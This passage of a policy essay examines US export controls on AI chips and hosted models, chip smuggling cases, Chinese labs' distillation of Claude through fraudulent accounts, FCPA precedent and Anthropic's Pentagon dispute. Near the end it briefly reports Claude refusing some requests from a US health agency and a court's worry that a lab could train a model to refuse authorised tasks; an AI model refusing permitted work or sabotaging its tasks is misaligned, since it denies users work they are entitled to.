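The episode affected other labs almost at once. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The government had requested this limit, which OpenAI called a short-term step towards wider availability. OpenAI had received no public order like the one sent to Anthropic. Axios reports that the company called the government's reviews unsustainable.

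The framework that the June executive order called for took shape in August. The White House decided not to publish it, but Axios' *Scoop* describes its main terms. The framework covers closed models, which a company keeps on its own systems, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, although it does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open-weight models. During a review of up to 30 days involving officials from several parts of the government, the lab must keep the new model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees can use it and record who uses it. It was unclear whether any foreign governments could count as trusted partners and get early access.

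The administration says the process is voluntary, and the executive order supports that claim. A lab can legally release a model without showing it to the government. But at the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler, the head of export controls, replied that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignores the order's process. He said this a month after what happened to Anthropic, so labs will feel some pressure to take part.

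Spencer Fane therefore argues that private orders backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework coercive in practice. One of the firm's clients had an interest in that conclusion, but Kessler's remark supports it. Anthropic's decision to keep coordinating with the government over foreign access to Mythos 5 after the company no longer needed a licence also supports it.

The arrangement gives labs less protection than a real licensing system in one respect, because a company applying for an ordinary licence can usually find out what standard it has to meet and who will decide. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on releasing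 frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

Anthropic and several of the order's critics think the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Amodei had called for this power, along with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, in an essay published days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should create a system with meaningful standards and a defined process. That would slow the government somewhat, because it would have to gather evidence and hear the company before acting. A law could limit the delay by allowing an emergency order for a few days, followed by a review. Under such a law, the government might still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would soon have had to show why other models with the same abilities could stay online.

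### Control over access, not over use

The order confirmed that a home state can stop a hosted model worldwide within hours. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as shipments that officials can trace by serial number. That is a fair objection to controls that try to separate foreign users from American ones, but the lab was an effective chokepoint for a complete shutdown.

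This power depended on Anthropic still controlling the models and choosing to obey an order of doubtful legality, and those conditions will not always hold. A lab that has published its weights no longer has that control. A lab willing to fight might have kept its models online while it asked a court to intervene, though its executives would have risked prosecution if the lab lost.

The government was much less successful at controlling foreign use precisely. In trying to cut off foreigners, it also cut off hundreds of millions of people with no connection to the concern, many of them American. The second letter's list of approved organisations was more precise, but only because it was short. Officials could not run the same checks on every small business and student who used Fable 5.

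The new classifier came closest to a rule about use, since it determines what Fable 5 will help with in every country. If a programmer in Kenya or Texas makes a request that looks too much like the technique Amazon found, an older model now answers it. The classifier checks the request, not who the programmer is or what she plans to do with the answer. The lab would have to learn much more about its customers to enforce a rule that let a foreign police force use a model to manage traffic but not to find dissidents, and the June order included no such rule.

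Lutnick said he feared that foreign intelligence services would use the models against the United States. The government did not act to protect people abroad. The Export Control Reform Act does list protecting human rights among the purposes of export controls, so the department could try to use the act to block a sale to an abusive police force. But section 744.22(b) covers military intelligence, and most police forces that track dissidents would fall outside it.

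Some of the foreigners who lost access were trying to make the models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It was still evaluating the two models when the order ended its access.

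## How well do export controls hold once chips and models are abroad?

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic ran both models itself. Most export controls apply to goods that have already left the country, so the government depends on foreign buyers, brokers and officials to respect American law. The United States has spent several years trying to control AI chips this way, and its record is the best evidence of how well similar controls on models might hold.

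### How US law follows goods abroad

An American product stays subject to US export rules wherever it goes. A company in Malaysia that buys a server full of AI chips from a Californian manufacturer needs a US licence to resell it to a company in China, a sale that lawyers call a re-export. It may even need a licence to pass the server to another company in Malaysia.

Other countries have not always accepted such claims. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Washington withdrew the restrictions within months.

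The foreign direct product rule applies to goods that have never been in the United States. It covers a foreign-made product if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a factory that depends on them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a version in August 2020 to stop foreign factories from supplying the Chinese company Huawei (BIS, 2023). A similar rule now covers advanced AI chips. This matters because Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, has most of them made in Taiwan.

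The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that nobody may supply with controlled items without a licence. Officials from several departments can add a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. That is much easier than convicting it of a crime. But the list identifies companies by name, so a smuggler can set up a new one that is not on it.

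BIS can send an official to check in person whether a buyer still has its goods. These end-use checks are possible only if the host state at least tolerates them. If BIS finds a violation, it can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. It can also issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from American goods and technology. Individuals convicted of breaking the export laws face up to 20 years in prison.

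BIS does this work with a small staff. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony to the House in July, Kessler (2026) put the enforcement unit's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $122 million, with 299 positions and only 25 enforcement officials overseas. The whole bureau received $235 million (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Kessler said enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and he asked Congress for $301 million, enough for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas.

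BIS's fines have grown faster than its staff, rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 by Kessler's count. A few large settlements make up most of such totals, so the increase does not necessarily mean that BIS is catching a larger share of violations.

### How many chips reached China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. Its median estimate was around 140,000.

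A later estimate is higher. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and the top of the range would be more than half.

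Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of chip smuggling. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left the legal supply chain. The researchers lowered this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold. The two results overlap, but the first depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected, and the second on patchy reports from journalists who spoke to sellers.

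Even if the median estimate is right, the controls still make computing power more expensive in China, where resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. They also push buyers towards sellers who offer no guarantee or technical support. But selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and the United States cannot make Chinese police act against the sellers.

The prosecutions show how large individual schemes can become:

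- **Hao Global.** A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.
- **Super Micro.** In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men. A company in Southeast Asia had allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.
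- **Greg Lui.** In October 2026 the FBI arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The FBI alleges that he sold them to the Chinese government.

The Super Micro case is the largest, and it shows the limits of inspections. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that the group showed the manufacturer's auditors thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China, and used some of the same replicas to try to fool a Commerce Department inspection. One of the three men charged, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers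 to China*. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, and the third man has not appeared in court. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

Better tracking would make this kind of fraud harder. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would tag the goods at the point of sale. This would help most between the factory and the first buyer. After the tagged shipment arrived, the buyer could still resell the chips unless someone kept checking.

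### Do the penalties deter companies?

The largest penalties have fallen on established companies, which have more to lose than a smuggler's front company.

| Company | What it supplied | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017 and 2018) | Telecoms equipment to Iran and North Korea | $892 million, then $1 billion plus $400 million in escrow |
| Seagate (2023) | Hard drives worth about $1.1 billion to Huawei | $300 million |
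| Cadence (2025) | Chip-design tools worth $45 million to a Chinese military university | More than $140 million |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Chip-making equipment sent on illegally to China | $252 million |

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, shows how powerful a denial order can be. BIS suspended such an order when ZTE settled in 2017, then activated it in April 2018 because the company had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, who had instead received bonuses. Without American components, ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. To have the ban lifted, it paid a second penalty and replaced its entire board, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). It also had to accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by BIS.

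Fines alone can be much less persuasive. In Seagate's case, BIS said that $300 million was more than twice its estimate of the company's net profit on the sales, so the profit was a little under $150 million. A company deciding whether to break the rules could compare that profit with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught:

expected gain = profit − (chance of detection × penalty)

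The table shows the result for a company that faced the same profit and penalty as Seagate, but hid its sales.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | $120 million gain |
| 25% | $75 million | $75 million gain |
| 50% | $150 million | None |
| 75% | $225 million | $75 million loss |

Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of diverted computing power. If a company's chance of getting caught were similar, a fine would have to be more than four times the profit to make the sales unprofitable on average. The law allows fines of that size. A fine of twice the value of Seagate's sales would have been about $2.2 billion, and a 25 percent chance of paying it gives an expected fine of roughly $550 million.

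This calculation leaves out prison, the cost of audits and the risk of a denial order, which all make violations less attractive. It also doesn't describe Seagate's reasoning, since Seagate was almost certain to attract attention after publicly announcing that it would keep selling to Huawei when its only two competitors had stopped. The calculation applies better to hidden sales, where the chance of detection is low and BIS cannot make up for that with fines based on profit alone.

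### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. For years this was usually legal, because the Commerce Department did not count remote access as an export. The department changed this for large users of advanced chips in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

The US rule on remote access to GPUs controls the supply of chips, not the rental of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure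 of chip power, or roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked data centres.

The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. The department can therefore control remote use through the physical chips without claiming that each use is an export, which is the weakest part of its legal case against Anthropic.

Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Under the rule, those that do not may face export restrictions. American officials cannot seize chips in Singapore, but a data centre that wants the next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply.

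A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

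The exemption for American companies may be a weakness. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so it should cover a subsidiary of a Chinese group, but it is less clear whether it would cover an American company owned by a Chinese individual.

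Enforcing the rule will also require finding out who is renting the computers, who owns that customer and how much power it uses. The rule makes chip exporters and data centres do much of this work. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its requirement for "robust due diligence on their customers". The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), but BIS's overstretched investigators will have to enforce it.

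### Hosted models: the labs' own bans

A model that a lab hosts should be easier to control than a chip, because nobody can physically smuggle it. But the lab must work out who is using a suspicious account before closing it.

The main American labs already try to keep out users in some countries under their own company policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking Chinese traffic to its API. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use them through its cloud service. A lab's regional ban may therefore not reach customers who buy through a reseller, unless the reseller follows the same policy.

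Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by companies from China or another excluded country. The US takes a similar approach to chips. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies even when they operate outside China.

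In February 2026 Anthropic published evidence that Chinese labs had got around its ban. It accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to improve their own models through distillation. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee.

| Chinese lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
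|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not stand out among busy programmers' accounts. Commercial services that resell access to American models helped spread the traffic, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

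Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for stricter chip controls, so it had an interest in presenting the copying as a serious threat. It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Sixteen million exchanges contain far fewer words than the trillions that labs use to train a frontier model. But a lab can improve particular skills, such as writing software, with a fairly small number of good answers, and Anthropic said the three labs had targeted its models' most valuable abilities.

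The episode shows that a regional ban works much better against ordinary users than against a determined company. Anthropic could shut off the accounts it found, which BIS cannot do with a smuggled chip, but it could not take back the answers those accounts had already received. A model trained on those answers also may not behave like the original. If US law required Claude to refuse a dangerous request, a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers would not have to refuse it.

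Stricter identity checks would help, but they could also exclude legitimate users. A lab could ask every business customer for company records and every heavy user for identification. Large companies could comply fairly easily, but a student in Nairobi might lack the right documents, and a dissident might have good reason not to hand them over. Checking only accounts with unusually heavy traffic would affect fewer people and be better suited to finding large-scale copying.

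### Why export controls do not cover open-weight models

American export rules do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything the public can get and freely pass on. The exemption covers scientific journals, textbooks and open-source software, and controls on these would face First Amendment objections. It also covers open-weight models that labs release freely.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of some very powerful models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule covered only closed models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead.

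The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and its November 2026 rule removed the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The United States therefore no longer has a specific licence requirement for the weights of frontier models, open or closed. To stop a lab from sending closed weights abroad, the government would probably have to use a private order like the one Anthropic received in June.

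Once a model's weights are public, recalling them is practically impossible. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove all the copies. A lab that deliberately publishes its weights would find them even harder to recall, because it has given everyone permission to copy them. Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models, is an American company, so the US government could try to make it remove a model, but people could still get the model from Chinese sites or from each other.

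The White House's August 2026 framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The framework relies on labs wanting good relations with Washington, so it has little influence over Chinese labs in any case.

Officials have also considered letting American companies host Chinese open models only if the companies guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Another option was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List. Both measures would mainly affect businesses in the United States and would not stop a company in Indonesia from running a Chinese model on its own computers.

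### Can foreign users switch to Chinese models?

Users who lose access to an American model can switch to an open Chinese one, usually with some loss of quality. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. The Chinese company Moonshot has since released Kimi K3. The gap also varies by task. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that some open models are approaching the frontier on cybersecurity tests but that closed models keep an advantage in the most difficult kinds of hacking.

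Hugging Face reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of downloads on its site over the previous year, more than American models. RUSI names Alibaba's Qwen as the most downloaded family. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one company may download a model many times for testing while another serves millions of people from a single copy. They also leave out most use of closed American models, which people reach through apps and APIs. So although Chinese labs lead in open models, they may not have more users overall.

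Countries that might lose access have a reason to switch in advance. RUSI argues that the June order showed allied countries they could lose a frontier model overnight, and it expects such measures to push governments towards open models and national projects. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

If the United States required its labs to refuse police forces that track dissidents, those forces would lose access to the most capable models. They could probably still track dissidents with an open model, since matching writing styles and summarising posts does not require the latest technology. The rule would still stop American companies from taking part in the abuse, but it would protect the dissidents only if the police could not find a good enough substitute.

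Export controls are more useful when a few months make a difference. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, an eight-month lead gives companies time to fix them before attackers get a comparable tool. The lead helps much less against harms that older models can already cause.

Chip controls can somewhat slow the switch to Chinese models, because serving a large model to many people takes powerful hardware. But they do not block that switch outside China. The November rule restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies, so a Kenyan hospital can still run Qwen on a few rented chips.

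### Could a lab move to another country?

A lab that disliked its home country's rules could try to move. Registering a new parent company takes little time, and a frontier model's weights fit on a few hard drives. But moving a company's legal home may not be enough to escape those rules, as the experience of Manus, a start-up founded in China, shows.

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis. The agent attracted wide attention when it launched in March 2025, and the American investment firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million funding round in the company. That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off most of its staff in China and stopped offering its service there. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

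China treated Manus as still under its control. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the sale and ordered the parties to undo it.

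China had more power over Manus's founders than over the company itself. Manus was registered and run in Singapore, and its buyer, Meta, was American, so Chinese officials could not enter Manus's offices or seize its servers. But the founders were Chinese citizens who had developed the early technology in China, and they were there when the authorities acted. Meta also has a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, because Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising on its platforms.

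Manus was also unusually easy to move. It had a small staff and built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it did not need large data centres of its own. A frontier lab would have to persuade thousands of employees to move abroad or work for a foreign parent company. It would also have to replace its computing capacity or keep using data centres in the country it was trying to leave.

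An American lab that moved to Singapore would still depend on the United States for chips. The foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips made in Taiwan, and since November exporters have needed a licence to send them to Singapore unless the buyer qualifies as an American company. The lab could lose that exemption by moving its headquarters. It would also remain subject to US law when it served American customers. The Commerce Department could try to stop the move with another private letter before the weights left the country.

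## Do home governments want to restrain their companies abroad?

The US government has restricted chips and models when it thought its own security was at stake. Protecting people in other countries is a different aim, and it can cost the home country's companies business. The strongest precedent for a government accepting that cost is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials.

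### How the United States came to police foreign bribes

In the mid-1970s, inquiries arising from the Watergate scandal led more than 400 American companies to admit questionable or illegal payments abroad, totaling over $300 million. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid a Japanese prime minister and other politicians and officials in several allied countries. Congress responded with the first national law against bribing another country's officials.

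Foreigners gain the most from such a law, since without it they pay too much for aircraft and roads. But Congress also had American interests in mind, because the scandals had embarrassed friendly governments during the Cold War and companies had hidden the payments from their American shareholders.

The FCPA applies wherever a bribe is paid, as long as there is a sufficient connection to the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that since 1977 it has applied to all US persons and to some foreign companies that issue securities. In 1998 Congress extended it to other foreigners who cause an act in the United States that furthers a bribe. A German company with shares listed in New York can therefore face American charges over a bribe paid in Argentina.

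Listed companies must also keep accurate books and maintain adequate internal controls. A company that records a bribe as a "consulting fee" breaks this rule even if investigators cannot prove which minister received the money. The rule makes enforcement much easier because the home state usually has jurisdiction over the company's books but not over the foreign minister.

Most cases against companies end in a settlement. The company typically admits the facts, pays a penalty and improves its controls, and prosecutors drop the charges a few years later if it keeps its promises. Companies that report themselves and cooperate pay less, so many hire lawyers to investigate their own foreign offices. Prosecutors brought few cases until the 2000s, but some later settlements were very large.

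| Company | Home state | Year | Total penalties, including payments to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Netherlands and France | 2020 | More than $3.9 billion, partly for arms export offences |
| Odebrecht and Braskem | Brazil | 2016 | At least $3.5 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | United States | 2020 | More than $2.9 billion |
| Siemens | Germany | 2008 | About $1.6 billion |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 2019 | More than $1 billion |

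Only one of these companies is American. The law began as a restraint on American business, but it also became a way to punish foreign competitors that won contracts through bribery.

### The 1997 convention

American companies had long complained that the FCPA bound them alone. Germany even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until 1999. Congress kept the law and in 1988 asked the president to seek an agreement with other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

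The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 took effect in 1999 and now has more than 40 members. Each member must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, and the members regularly review one another's enforcement. Article 5 bars them from letting national economic interest or relations with another country influence an investigation or prosecution.

Britain soon tested that promise. In December 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems over sales to Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Britain's highest court upheld the decision in 2008. But American prosecutors also pursued BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to making false statements about its anti-bribery programme, among other things, and paid $400 million. Britain passed a much stricter bribery law the same year. Another country with power over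 the company had partly made up for its home state's decision to put security first.

China never joined the convention. It made foreign bribery a crime in 2011, but has rarely, if ever, been known to prosecute its companies for it.

### The pause of 2025 and what followed

In February 2025 President Trump paused most FCPA enforcement for 180 days. He ordered the attorney general to write guidelines that would "prioritize American interests" and American competitiveness, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). He also alleged in the order that earlier enforcement had usurped the president's authority over foreign affairs, according to the Daily Journal. The concern for competitiveness repeated the old complaint about unfair competition, even though many of America's competitors now had similar laws.

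The Justice Department effectively ended the pause when it issued the guidelines on 9 June. Under them, prosecutors should focus on serious misconduct and cases that affect American economic and security interests, and should limit the burden on US companies abroad, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Drug cartels are another priority. Prosecutors should also not penalise "routine business practices in other nations", according to PubKGroup's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*. A bribe that harms only people in a poor country is still illegal, but it is a lower priority than one that makes an American company lose a contract.

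The record since then is mixed. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped cases just before trial and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) apparently disbanded a specialised unit, but also that prosecutors won several trial convictions and indicted a corporation for the first time in 15 years. That corporation was the parent of Smartmatic, a maker of voting machines that Trump's allies had falsely accused of rigging the 2020 election. The company says the charge, over alleged bribes in the Philippines, is political. In November 2025 a Guatemalan telecoms company agreed to pay more than $118 million in a case that closely fits the new priorities because it involved drug money.

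Justice Department officials told a conference late that year that enforcement had returned to a "more traditional cadence", according to Spagnolo, Jezierski and Price (2025), in *FCPA Enforcement is Back*. But Paul, Weiss reports that the department's FCPA unit had lost about a third of its prosecutors since the start of 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) reports that the department and the SEC remained focused on other priorities.

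The FCPA is still law. A president can pause prosecutions, but only Congress can repeal it, and a later administration can prosecute bribes from this period if it acts within the time limit, usually five years. Other countries can also act. Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025, and Mondaq describes foreign authorities as increasingly assertive where the United States has pulled back.

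### A government that wants to sell

The US government is helping its AI companies win foreign customers, which gives it a strong reason not to impose costs on them. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy.

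The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Companies must follow export controls and US policies on end users. But the order does not require them to assess whether a foreign ministry might use a package against its country's citizens.

The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights say that states should take extra steps to prevent abuses by companies that receive substantial government support, including by requiring human rights due diligence where appropriate. A government could make due diligence a condition of a loan without passing a new extraterritorial law, and a company that wants the loan has a good reason to accept.

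The US government may soon have a more direct interest in the labs' sales. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have favoured taking shares in AI companies, after the government acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Washington has also pressed foreign regulators to go easier on American technology companies.

US chip policy shows how commercial aims can compete even with security. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

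A Commerce Department rule set the terms in January 2026. Officials review each application individually, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Nvidia may send China at most half as many chips as it sells to American customers. Buyers must have security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes. The government arranged to collect its share through a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

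These terms protect American buyers, revenue and, to some extent, security, but they do not limit how a Chinese company may use the chips to monitor people in China. The sales may still have a security rationale, since officials argued they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But a government that takes a quarter of the proceeds has less reason to refuse the next application.

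### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

The US government is also a military customer, and in 2026 it punished Anthropic for trying to restrict how the armed forces used its model, Claude. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov, obtained through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

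Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts or switch off a model that the department had deployed, so it relied entirely on the contract to enforce these limits.

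In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

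Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

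#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Hegseth had misused this law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process.

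Lin pointed to government behaviour that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, the official who had written the case against the company emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also dropped its early claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

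The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under a 2018 government purchasing law. It held, by two votes to one, that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

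The majority's concern does not depend on Anthropic having a remote off switch, because a lab can train a refusal into the next version of a model. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US disease control agency, but this gives the concern only a little support, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems the better one, since the law is aimed at hidden sabotage and Anthropic had openly told its customer what it would not agree to.

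The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

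The government has a serious argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its armed forces fight, and that commanders need to know their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But this is a better reason to change suppliers than to try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

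Even Anthropic's position offered foreigners limited protection, because its surveillance limit covered only Americans. Its limit on autonomous weapons would have protected people abroad, but "all lawful uses" replaces that limit with whatever American law allows. American law also restricts surveillance of foreigners abroad far less than surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth had ordered the department to put the "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts, so other labs face the same demand.

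### What is known about Claude in Venezuela

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in early January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing unnamed people, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a data company that works closely with the Pentagon. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic would not say whether the military had used Claude in any specific operation, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors*. The public evidence does not show whether Claude helped plan the raid, sorted intelligence or did something more routine.

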